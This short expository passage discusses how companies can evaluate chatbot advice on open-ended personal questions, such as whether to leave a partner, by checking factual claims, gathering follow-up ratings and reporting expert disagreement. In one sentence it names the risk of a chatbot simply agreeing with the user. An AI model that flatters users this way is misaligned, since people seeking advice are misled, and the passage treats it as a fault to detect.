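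Many requests without a single right answer still have parts that an expert can check. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her boyfriend, an expert can check any claims the advice makes about tenancy law, and a reader can judge whether it considered his side or simply agreed with her. The company can ask her a month later whether the advice helped, though her answer will partly depend on how things turned out. Experts will disagree about some of the advice, so the company should report how often they do and avoid treating small differences between chatbots as real.

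When a grieving user mainly needs comfort, her rating of the tone is evidence about the outcome, and an auditor has to check only the claims in the reply.
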